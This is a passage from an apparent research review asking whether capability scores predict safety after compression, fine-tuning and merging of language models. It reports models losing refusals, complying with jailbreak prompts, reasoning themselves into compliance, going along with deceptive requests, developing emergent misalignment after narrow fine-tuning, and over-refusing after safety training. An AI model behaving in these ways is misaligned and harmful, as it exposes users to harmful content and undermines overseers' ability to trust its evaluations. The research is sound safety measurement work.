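Quantized models mostly kept their average levels of bias and toxicity, but the levels for particular groups changed. An 8-bit copy of Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 4.92 on WikiText-2, very close to the 4.88 that Lin and colleagues measured for the original. Yet its bias score on questions about age rose by 9.4 points, while its score on questions combining race and gender fell by 1.2. A 4-bit AWQ copy showed almost the same pattern.

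The results for truthfulness come closest to a test of whether a capability score can stand in for another property. Xu and colleagues measured it with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. These are some of the results for the smaller Tülu-2 model:

| Version of Tülu-2-7B | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| 8-bit quantization | 46.7 | 57.8 |
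| 4-bit quantization with GPTQ | 41.5 | 56.3 |
| Half the weights pruned with SparseGPT, after fine-tuning | 39.6 | 57.5 |
| Half the weights pruned with SparseGPT, before fine-tuning | 41.5 | 36.5 |
| Half the weights pruned with Wanda, after fine-tuning | 36.7 | 41.9 |

Xu and colleagues compared pruning before fine-tuning with pruning after it in eight settings. Pruning first gave a better MMLU score every time, but truthfulness was higher in four settings and lower in the other four, so the MMLU score did not help predict which version was more truthful. Two of the versions had the same MMLU score of 41.5 but differed by about 20 points in truthfulness. This is a small sample from one model, and truthfulness is a different property from refusal, but any claim that capability scores can stand in for safety tests needs this kind of comparison.

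Perplexity also depends on the dialect of the test text. Both Llama-2 base models had higher perplexity on African American English than on standard English, and the gap remained after compression. A model with half its weights pruned still had lower perplexity on standard English than the uncompressed model had on African American English.

The other study, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), by Hong, Duan and colleagues, applied five compression methods to three models and measured eight aspects of trustworthiness, including ethics, fairness and robustness. Models quantized to 4 bits remained about as trustworthy as the originals, and moderate quantization sometimes improved ethics and fairness. Pruning half the weights or quantizing to 3 bits made models significantly less trustworthy. Hong and colleagues concluded that ordinary performance tests alone could not reveal this added risk.

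Later studies that average over several aspects of trustworthiness broadly support the finding about 4-bit quantization. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) found losses of less than 2% in Qwen2.5 models with more than 1.5 billion weights. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, lost 4% under AWQ but was more stable under GPTQ. Studies of bias alone are less reassuring. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantization increased stereotyping and unfairness but reduced toxicity. Li (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, calls the literature mixed and even contradictory, partly because studies define fairness differently.

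A safety average can mislead, as a capability average can. *UniComp* (2026) used Wanda to prune half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. The first removed the weights judged least important wherever they were, and the second removed exactly two of every four neighboring weights, a pattern that suits some hardware. The model's score for avoiding stereotypes fell from 78.7 to 70.2 with the first method and to 55.4 with the second. But the second method gave the higher overall fairness score, 93.5 against 85.0. That score averages three results, each as a percentage of the original model's, and a gain on one of the other two outweighed the loss on stereotypes.

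*QuantiBias* (2026) recommends testing each quantized version for bias before release. Most direct tests of refusal in compressed models came in 2025 and 2026.

### Capability and safety across different models

Even if perplexity misses some changes, more capable models might still be safer in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how closely safety benchmarks follow capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress.

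They first combined 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, into one score for each of 26 chat models. They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which keeps a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmarks along which the models differed most. If *z<sub>ij</sub>* is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j* and *w<sub>j</sub>* is that benchmark's weight, the model's capability score is

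$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij}$$

This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. It ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Ren and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. The correlation is 1 if the two measures put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. A higher score on any of the safety benchmarks means a safer model.

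| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attempts to get harmful answers | −0.28 to −0.43 |
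| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues estimated that around half of safety benchmarks largely measure capability. Scores on benchmarks that test knowledge tended to correlate strongly with capability, though a benchmark's name did not reliably indicate whether its scores would. BBQ, a test of social bias, has some questions that contain enough information to answer and others that don't. Scores on the first set correlated with capability at 0.77 and scores on the second at −0.37.

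More capable models did slightly worse on the jailbreak tests, which come closest to measuring refusals. So even a team choosing between different models in 2024 could not have used capability scores to pick the one that best resisted misuse. The correlations describe the chat models of that time, and Ren and colleagues recommended rechecking them regularly as training methods change.

### Why these correlations don't predict the effect of a modification

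The strong correlations between capability and safety scores are little help in predicting what happens when a developer changes one model. As with Baker and Kramer's perfect correlate, a modification could lower every model's safety score by 20 points without changing capability, and the two scores would still correlate as strongly among the modified models as before.

The correlation across models may also come from a common cause, such as the developer's resources. TruthfulQA scores correlated as strongly with the computing power used in training (0.83) as with capability. Quantizing a finished model doesn't change how it was trained.

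Ren and colleagues give an example of a measure that behaves differently in the two situations. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and what actually happened, and researchers use it to test whether a model's confidence is justified. Across chat models, good Brier scores went almost perfectly with accuracy on MMLU (0.955). Within one model, however, the two can come apart. Suppose a model is always 90% confident and is right 70% of the time. Its Brier score is

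$$0.7 \times (1 - 0.9)^2 + 0.3 \times (0 - 0.9)^2 = 0.25$$

If a developer lowers a model's stated confidence to 70% and leaves its answers alone, the score improves to 0.21, although accuracy hasn't changed. The correlation across models is high because differences in accuracy far outweigh differences in how well the models judge their own reliability.

A weak correlation across models does not guarantee independence either. Capability and jailbreak resistance were only weakly correlated among the chat models in Ren's study, but compression severe enough to make a model produce nonsense would change its results on both.

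## Fine-tuned and merged models that keep their scores and lose refusals, 2023 to 2026

Developers fine-tune a model to raise at least one score, such as accuracy on customers' questions, and may also run a general benchmark to check that the model hasn't gotten worse at other tasks. In 2023, researchers began testing how fine-tuning affects refusals.

### Ordinary training data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on three popular, harmless datasets. Alpaca and Dolly consist of everyday requests with helpful answers. LLaVA-Instruct, which they used only for Llama-2, consists of questions about images. After training each model for one pass through the data, they sent it 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories of forbidden use. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 for a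 refusal to 5 for fully carrying out the request.

The harmfulness rate, the share of replies that scored 5, rose in all five experiments. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. Llama-2 started below 1% and reached 16.1% after Alpaca, 12.1% after Dolly and 18.8% after LLaVA-Instruct. Refusals weakened most consistently for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

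GPT-3.5 Turbo also became less helpful after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Its score on MT-Bench, which grades general helpfulness out of 10, fell from 8.00 to 6.68, so a team watching that score would have had a reason to investigate. But Qi and colleagues expected the drop, because the model's earlier training was already better than what another instruction dataset could provide. A developer who fine-tunes for one task might accept a lower general score in exchange for a better task score, without suspecting that refusals had changed too.

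Longer training on Alpaca reduced the harmfulness rate to 27.3% after three passes and 23.0% after five. But after five passes, about 37% of replies still lacked any standard refusal phrase, compared with 11% before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues suggest that the harmfulness rate fell because the overtrained model had become worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones.

### Newer models

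Evidence on models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 is mixed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K's mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, also trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. Its accuracy rose by more than 22 points, but its share of harmful replies rose by less than two points.

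The two papers measured safety differently, and small details can affect the results. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly large differences in safety results.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four models on each of four tasks with checkable answers: GSM8K, two sets of science questions, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. For each of the 16 combinations, they selected the version with the highest task accuracy, since a developer would probably release that one. They sent each selected version 1,840 harmful prompts and used a judge model, Llama Guard 3, to label the replies.

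Accuracy rose in all 16 cases. The share of harmful replies stayed within two percentage points of the original in nine cases, rose by more than that in four and fell by more than that in three. All three of those falls came from Qwen3-4B, which had started with an unusually high rate of 27%.

The two largest increases are doubtful. Both came from Qwen models trained on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. Qwen3-4B began to answer harmful requests with single letters too, and Llama Guard labeled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter contains no harmful information. The model's accuracy on ARC rose, but it lost the ability to hold a conversation.

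The remaining results depend on when the researchers measured safety and which prompts they used. Safety generally worsened during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered, while accuracy kept rising. This may partly explain the difference from Qi's main results, which came after a single pass. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful prompts.

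*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that, among models fine-tuned for medicine, UltraMedical was safer than the model it came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can also cause harmful behavior in unrelated conversations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, and the models then gave toxic answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational material, so flawed code alone can't explain it.

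*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became misaligned after training on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers. Training on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance caused more misalignment than training on the insecure code.

Researchers usually measure the effect with eight open-ended questions. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and found that the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the dataset. The average rate across the models was 18% after training on incorrect financial advice and about zero after training on insecure code.

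Low misalignment rates are hard to interpret. *Position* (2026) reports rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after training on two harmless datasets, compared with 4.0% for insecure code in an earlier study. Rates this low could come from a general weakening of safety training or from lost capability.

To separate these explanations, Domingues and colleagues tested for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and discrimination, with 3,202 prompts. For each fine-tuned model, they left out prompts on the subject of its training data. If a model misbehaves at a rate *r* before training and *r*′ after it, the shift is

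$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

For example, an increase from 20% to 36% is a shift of 0.2, because it is a fifth of the largest possible increase. The capability measure was the average change on ARC, GSM8K and a test of following instructions.

Capability changed by less than two points in six of the eight models, yet their average shifts ranged from almost zero to 0.31. Two versions of Gemma 3 had nearly identical shifts of 0.22, although the larger one gained 1.3 points of capability and the smaller one lost 5.9. Qwen3-8B's average capability score rose by one point even though its share of coherent replies fell by 26.5 points.

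Refusal rates did not reflect some of the damage either. The larger Gemma model refused slightly more often after fine-tuning, even though its misalignment increased. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then tested it with StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. The test showed no strong sign of misalignment because the model gave harmful answers mostly to innocent questions.

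Qwen3.8-27B, one of the newest models in the comparison, barely changed. This is only weak evidence that newer models are more resistant, because the fine-tuning left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some differences between models may be due to chance.

### Training for reasoning

Developers also train models to write out their reasoning before they answer, which raises scores in mathematics and science. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that the reasoning model s1.1-32B had higher reasoning accuracy than the model it came from, but its harmful score was more than three times as high. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) describes the same trade-off after fine-tuning on GSM8K problems with worked solutions.

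Models can lose refusals after training on worked solutions that contain nothing harmful. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) traces part of this loss to the reasoning that s1.1-7B writes when it receives a harmful request. Certain sentences in that reasoning made the model represent the request internally as less harmful, and the model then became more likely to comply.

A model can score well in mathematics and still behave unsafely. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) tested several reasoning models that all scored around 90% on GSM8K. One of them, OT-7B, gave harmful replies to more than 40% of the requests in JailbreakBench, although its developers had started from a model with safety training.

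Latif, Dailey and colleagues (*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, 2026) better isolated the effect of reasoning by switching Qwen3's thinking mode on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. With thinking on, unsafe final answers became more common at all four model sizes, by 1.7 to 9.1 points, though the smallest increase could be due to chance. They also compared two versions of OLMo 3 that share a base model. On SORRY-Bench, the reasoning version gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of requests and the ordinary chat version to 3.9%. But the two versions had different training data, so reasoning may not be the cause.

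### Merging

Merging can weaken or restore safety, depending on which models a developer combines. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged two chat models with their base models, which had been trained only to predict text. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic writing, fell nearly to the base models' level. Scores on WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for building weapons and closely tracks general capability, barely changed.

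The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. This is reasonable with regard to what criminals can obtain, but a company that puts the merged model in its product still exposes its customers to more toxic replies.

Merging a fine-tuned model with a safer one can preserve or restore its safety. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merged selected layers of Llama-2 after training on GSM8K, and harmful replies fell by about three quarters with little or no loss of accuracy. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) combined models from before and after fine-tuning. The merged models often did better on the new task and kept their safety, although no merging method was best for every category of harm.

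### Safety data as a repair

Some researchers reply that developers can prevent the damage by mixing a few safety examples, such as refusals of harmful requests, into the training data. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024), a small number of these examples can make a model much safer without making it less useful.

Qi and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they added safety examples to Alpaca. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 31.8% without any safety examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. Even the best mixture undid less than half of the damage. Some of the more encouraging evidence comes from models that started with no safety training and so had more room to improve. Safety examples can also cause over-refusal, as Latif and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

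Developers can also repair a model after fine-tuning. Latif and colleagues did this with VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-3B, using only 30 training prompts, half of them harmful. Their method tries small random changes to the weights, favors those that increase refusals of harmful requests and improve answers to harmless ones, and keeps the weights close to their starting values. The share of unsafe replies fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, slightly below Qwen2.5-3B's 10.5%. This was a single training run, and the same judge model supplied both the training signal and the final labels, so the true improvement may be smaller.

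Safety repairs reduce capability by widely varying amounts. In *Safety Tax*, safety training that included reasoning reduced average reasoning accuracy by 7%, while training on direct refusals reduced it by 31%. The repair in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* brought harmful replies close to zero and reduced accuracy by less than 3%. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained a model to give more considerate refusals, which improved the quality of the refusals but lowered the model's MMLU score by about four points.

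A quick repair may also be less thorough than it looks. Rao and colleagues seemed to have corrected their misaligned model with just 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid improvement disappeared once the researchers made the lengths similar.

Capability scores would rarely have shown that these models needed repair. VibeThinker-3B solved 186 of 200 mathematics problems before the repair and 185 after it, and the model in *Safety Tax* reasoned more accurately before its safety training. A team choosing between versions by these scores would have kept the unsafe ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on Alpaca is an exception, because its general score had fallen sharply.

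### Capability and safety side by side

The table pairs the two kinds of change. Arrows run from before the modification to after it, and a higher misalignment shift is worse.

| Modification | Capability | Safety | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained on Alpaca | MT-Bench 8.00 → 6.68 | Harmfulness rate 5.5% → 31.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on GSM8K | Task accuracy 45.9% → 68.5% | Harmful replies 5.1% → 6.9% | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |
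| Llama-3.2-1B, trained on BoolQ | Task accuracy 42.1% → 87.3% | Harmful replies 9.4% → 17.1% | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on science questions with reasoning | Task accuracy 23.7% → 77.7% | Harmful replies 6.8% → 5.7% | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on GSM8K | Task accuracy 57.7% → 72.8% | Harmful replies 27.0% → 8.5% | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-12B, average of 13 narrow datasets | Up 1.3 points | Misalignment shift 0.22 | Domingues and colleagues |
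| Ministral-3-14B, same datasets | Down 6.7 points | Misalignment shift 0.57 | Domingues and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-27B, same datasets | Up 0.2 points | Misalignment shift 0.00 | Domingues and colleagues |
| s1.1-32B, trained for reasoning | Reasoning accuracy rose | Harmful score 16.7 → 60.4 | *Safety Tax* |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, merged toward its base model | WMDP between 60% and 62% throughout | ToxiGen safety fell to about the base model's level | *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* |
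| Fine-tuned Llama-2, merged for safety | GSM8K 27.0%, near the best version tested | Harmful replies 27.8% → 7.5% | *SafeMERGE* |
| VibeThinker-3B, repaired with 30 prompts | Mathematics 93.0% → 92.5% | Unsafe replies 15.4% → 9.9% | Latif and colleagues |
| VibeThinker-3B, repaired by a standard reinforcement-learning method | Mathematics 93.0% → 88.0% | Unsafe replies 15.4% → 15.2% | Latif and colleagues |
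| A model trained on considerate refusals | MMLU down about 4 points | Refusal quality up 28% | *PsychoSafe* |

A large drop in capability is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't predict how safety changes. In the four rows where capability fell noticeably, safety worsened in two, stayed about the same in one and improved in one. Rising scores don't predict the change either. Scores rose for both the Qwen3-4B model trained on GSM8K, which became much safer, and s1.1-32B, which became much less safe.

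The Canadian results allow a rough version of the two-stage method from medicine, with each of the 16 fine-tuned models treated as one trial. The *R*² between the gain in task accuracy and the change in harmful replies is about 0.02. Leaving out the two Qwen models trained on ARC raises it only to 0.10, far below the 0.49 threshold that Germany's IQWiG uses to reject a surrogate measure in drug assessments. The estimate is imprecise because the 16 models come from only four originals. It also uses accuracy on the training task, and a broader capability score might predict the change in harmful replies better.

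## Compressed models tested for refusal, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, several researchers tested whether compressed copies of models still refuse harmful requests. Some copies lost most of their refusals, many barely changed, and a few refused more than the original. Steady quality scores look more reassuring after quantization than after fine-tuning, because they suggest the copy is still nearly the same model.

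### Fifty-one combinations of model and format

Kadadekar measured both quality and safety on 51 copies of six models, the largest with about seven billion weights. Most copies used GGUF, a file format popular for running models on ordinary computers, at levels from full precision down to about 2 bits per weight. Another 11 were compressed to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ. Six of the 51 copies served as baselines for the 45 compressed ones.

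The quality tests used up to 735 prompts per copy, on tasks such as summarizing, answering questions and writing code. BERTScore, the main quality score, uses a small language model to compare the words of a reply with those of a reference answer. Kadadekar also used ROUGE-L, which is based on word sequences that the two texts share, and a measure of coherence. The safety tests used 468 prompts covering direct harmful requests from the AdvBench set, jailbreak prompts, truthfulness and social bias.

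Kadadekar then looked for *hidden-danger* copies, which a team that checked only quality would probably approve. A copy meets this rule if its quality falls by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. A near case may lose up to 5 points of quality. Nine copies met the rule and one was a near case. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. These are four of them:

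| Model and method | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |

All ten drops in refusal rate are multiples of 1/220, so each rate apparently comes from 220 prompts. Even the smallest drop, 11.4 percentage points, would then mean 25 fewer refusals.

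Some failures showed up in quality scores. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored lower on quality and also refused less often, so an ordinary quality check would have screened them out.

The results also depended heavily on the format. In this table, the changes in refusal come from a judge model's labels:

| Format | Copies | Hidden-danger copies | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
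|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, about 5 to 8 bits | 16 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, about 4 bits (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, about 3 bits | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, about 2 bits | 6 | 1, plus the near case | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The number of bits therefore predicted the damage to refusals poorly. The 4-bit GGUF copies kept their refusals much better than the 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ copies, although Kadadekar's full set of checks still rejected one of the six GGUF copies.

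### Opposite trends in different models

Kadadekar also calculated the correlation between each quality measure and each safety measure across the copies of each model. For all 36 pairs of measures, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. For example, copies with higher BERTScores tended to refuse more in three models and less in the other three.

Kadadekar describes this as a case of *Simpson's paradox*, in which the trend in combined data differs from the trends within the groups that make it up. Suppose a team tests three copies of each of two models:

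| | Quality scores of the three copies | Refusal rates of the same copies |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60, 62, 64 | 50%, 45%, 40% |
| Model B | 70, 72, 74 | 90%, 85%, 80% |

Across all six copies, quality and refusals correlate at 0.87, because model B is better at both. Within each model, though, the copy with the highest quality refuses least. If the team used the combined trend to choose among copies of one model, it would pick the least safe one.

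Kadadekar's data fit the textbook pattern only loosely, because the models disagree with one another as well as with the combined trend. This split doesn't establish that better quality really goes with fewer refusals in some models. If quality and refusals were unrelated, each model's correlation would be positive or negative by chance, and all six models would agree in only about one pairing in 32. The rest would split, much as they did in the data. The results give a team no basis for assuming either direction when it compresses a new model.

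### A quality score that rises after compression

The three copies with the largest refusal losses all had higher BERTScores than their originals. Rounding a model's weights removes information, so it is unlikely to have made Llama-3.2-1B 8 points better at its tasks. The increase more plausibly reflects something other than quality. For example, shorter or more direct replies may resemble the reference answers more closely without being more useful.

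The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-1B also gained almost the same amount, 8.27 and 8.49 points, although the two methods round weights differently. This suggests a shared cause. Kadadekar ran these copies in different software from the GGUF copies, and a difference in set-up, such as prompt formatting, might both raise BERTScore and reduce refusals. In that case, some of the lost refusals would not come from rounding, but a team that deployed the same set-up would still have an unsafe system.

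The hidden-danger rule treats any rise in quality as reassuring. If it also excluded copies whose BERTScore rose by more than 2 points, five of the nine would remain, and their refusal losses range from 12 to 23 points. A team that investigated large changes in either direction would have caught the worst failures but still approved those five.

### Disagreement over what counts as a refusal

The size of the losses depends on the labeling method. The judge model's labels give smaller maximum changes in refusal than those reported for individual copies, so the reported changes seem to come from a search for standard refusal phrases. Among GPTQ copies, for example, the largest change was 68.2 points in the list of hidden-danger copies but 51.4 by the judge's labels. The 3-bit hidden-danger copy lost 13.6 points in that list but at most 8.2 by the judge's labels, which is below the rule's threshold.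 For one copy of Mistral-7B, the two methods gave refusal rates 65 points apart.

Kadadekar's second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 91% of direct harmful requests and 86% of jailbreak prompts, but on only 74% of truthfulness questions. Claude Sonnet 4 was stricter about replies that gave harmful content after a disclaimer. None of the ten hidden-danger and near cases changed category under its labels, so one judge's quirks are unlikely to have produced the main result. However, both judges are language models and could make the same mistakes, and Kadadekar did not have people label the replies.

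### Warning signs in the wording of refusals

Kadadekar noticed that copies with fewer refusals also worded the remaining ones differently. Models often begin most refusals with the same phrase. In the damaged copies, that phrase became less common, the openings became more varied and the refusals became longer. Kadadekar built a screening score from four measurements of these changes:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i$$

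Here φ<sub>i</sub> is the size of the change in one measurement, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the copies in the study. The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is larger for measurements that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk, and a score of 0.40 or more counts as high. The GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.43.

The screen put 23 of the 45 copies in the low-risk group, and none of the ten hidden-danger or near cases was among them. The result was the same when Kadadekar left each copy out when calculating the weights used to score it. However, Kadadekar chose the four measurements and the cutoffs using the same 45 copies. With only ten dangerous cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of them the screen would catch has a lower bound of 72%.

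The screen needs a sample of the copy's refusals, so a team still has to send the copy harmful requests. It mainly saves the work of labeling the replies. It also can't assess the worst case, a copy that refuses nothing, because there are no refusals to measure. When Kadadekar tried the screen on published replies from a model that had refused none of 100 requests, the score was zero. Kadadekar treats such cases as having insufficient data, but a team that looked only at the score would see low risk.

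### Rounding error compared with random error

Any change to a model's weights can alter some replies, so a study needs a way to tell damage from ordinary instability. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used 8-bit copies of three models as a control. These copies predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals, but in one test the judge's label still changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, depending on the model. The changes went in both directions and left the overall rates about the same. Kaya therefore compared rates on identical prompts and checked each 4-bit result against the 8-bit one.

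The clearest result came from Llama-3.2-3B. Kaya saw signs of a shift on 200 jailbreak prompts and then tested for it on 400 others. The original model complied with 180 of the 400 and the 4-bit copy with 139, a drop of 10.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.0). The 8-bit copy's drop was 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless prompts when they were written in the style of jailbreaks. Its refusal rate on 210 such prompts rose from 9.5% to 15.2%, while its rate on plainly worded safe prompts stayed at about 17%. The copy seems to have become more likely to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Kaya had not planned this comparison, so its result is less certain than the main one.

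Kaya then tested whether any error of the same size would have had the same effect. Let *W* be the original weights and *E* the rounding error, so the 4-bit copy is *W* + *E*. Kaya made six copies with artificial errors as large as *E*, three by shuffling the values of *E* among neighboring weights and three by replacing them with random noise. Kaya also reversed the error, to give *W* − *E*, and made copies with half and twice the error.

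The six random errors changed compliance by −7.3 to +6.5 points, with an average of −1.1. The reversed error raised compliance by 3.7 points, although that could be chance. Doubling the real error lowered compliance by 17.8 points. The direction of the shift therefore seems to depend on the pattern of rounding error. The size of the error may matter too, since the three shuffled errors alone averaged −4.8 points, almost half the effect of the real error.

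The next table compares these shifts with perplexity, which Kaya's measurements allow one to calculate for the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts.

| Copy of Llama-3.2-3B | Change in perplexity | Change in compliance with jailbreaks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | About 0% | −1.3 |
| Half of the 4-bit error | +0.5% | −5.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | +3.3% | +1.0 |
| Default 4-bit method | +3.9% | −10.3 |
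| GPTQ, 4-bit | +4.4% | −5.2 |
| MXFP4, another 4-bit format | +7.1% | −16.0 |
| Six random errors, average | +6% to +7% | −1.1 |

The half-size error lowered log-likelihood by only 0.005 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms of probabilities), which raised perplexity by 0.5%. A team that allowed perplexity to rise by 2% would have approved this copy, although its compliance had fallen by 5.8 points. No actual quantization method produces exactly this error, but the same mismatch appeared in real copies. AWQ and the default method raised perplexity by similar amounts, and only the default method clearly changed refusals.

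The compressed Llama-3.2-3B refused more often than the original, a change that perplexity did not reflect. Kaya found the opposite shift in Qwen2.5-3B, whose 4-bit copy produced harmful content more often than the original. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift.

All three models are small, and Kaya recorded only one reply to each prompt, cut off after 128 tokens. The main judge was itself a 4-bit model.

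### Pruning, distillation and other quantization methods

Other studies also found that a method's effect on safety depends on the model. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested two models on 1,067 harmful or sensitive questions. These are the shares of replies that their judge model labeled safe:

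| 4-bit method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK was the safest of the three methods for Llama and the least safe for Mistral, so a team couldn't have used the results for one model to choose a method for the other.

Kharinaev and colleagues also tested a copy of Llama that had been edited to remove its ability to refuse, which makes it possible to check whether a safety measurement detects a real difference. Five linguists labeled its replies, and 59% were safe, compared with 91% for the original. Yet both versions averaged 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. An unchanged SafetyBench average therefore gives little reason to think that a model still refuses. Steady scores on general knowledge tests are even weaker evidence, because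 those tests aren't about safety.

*UniComp* extends the comparison to pruning and distillation. Across 17 compressed versions of two models, the share of performance that a version retained had a rank correlation of −0.04 with its safety score, but it correlated strongly with truthfulness (0.73), robustness (0.86) and ethics (0.90). A capability score may therefore predict some aspects of trustworthiness reasonably well but be useless for predicting refusals.

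Compression reduced safety scores more than capability scores in some models and less in others. Llama-3.1-8B with half its weights pruned by Wanda kept only 40% of its reasoning performance but all of its safety score. Qwen-2.5-7B quantized with GPTQ kept 99% of its reasoning performance but 87% of its safety score. A smaller model distilled from Qwen kept 92% of the knowledge score and 72% of the safety score.

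The correlation of −0.04 comes from only 17 points, which are compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.45. The knowledge scores alone have a correlation with safety of −0.23 among the Llama versions and +0.33 among the Qwen versions. This resembles Kadadekar's split between models, and chance could explain both. The safety score averages refusals of harmful requests with a measure of over-refusal, so a loss on one can offset a gain on the other.

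*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared two 4-bit compression methods on Qwen3-4B. The model fulfilled 14.7% of harmful requests at full precision, 11.0% after AWQ and 19.0% after a simpler method. With 300 prompts, both changes from full precision could be due to chance. The simpler method had a clearer effect on deception, raising the share of deceptive requests the model went along with from 42.7% to 53.7%. The model's score for following explicit instructions fell by only one point.

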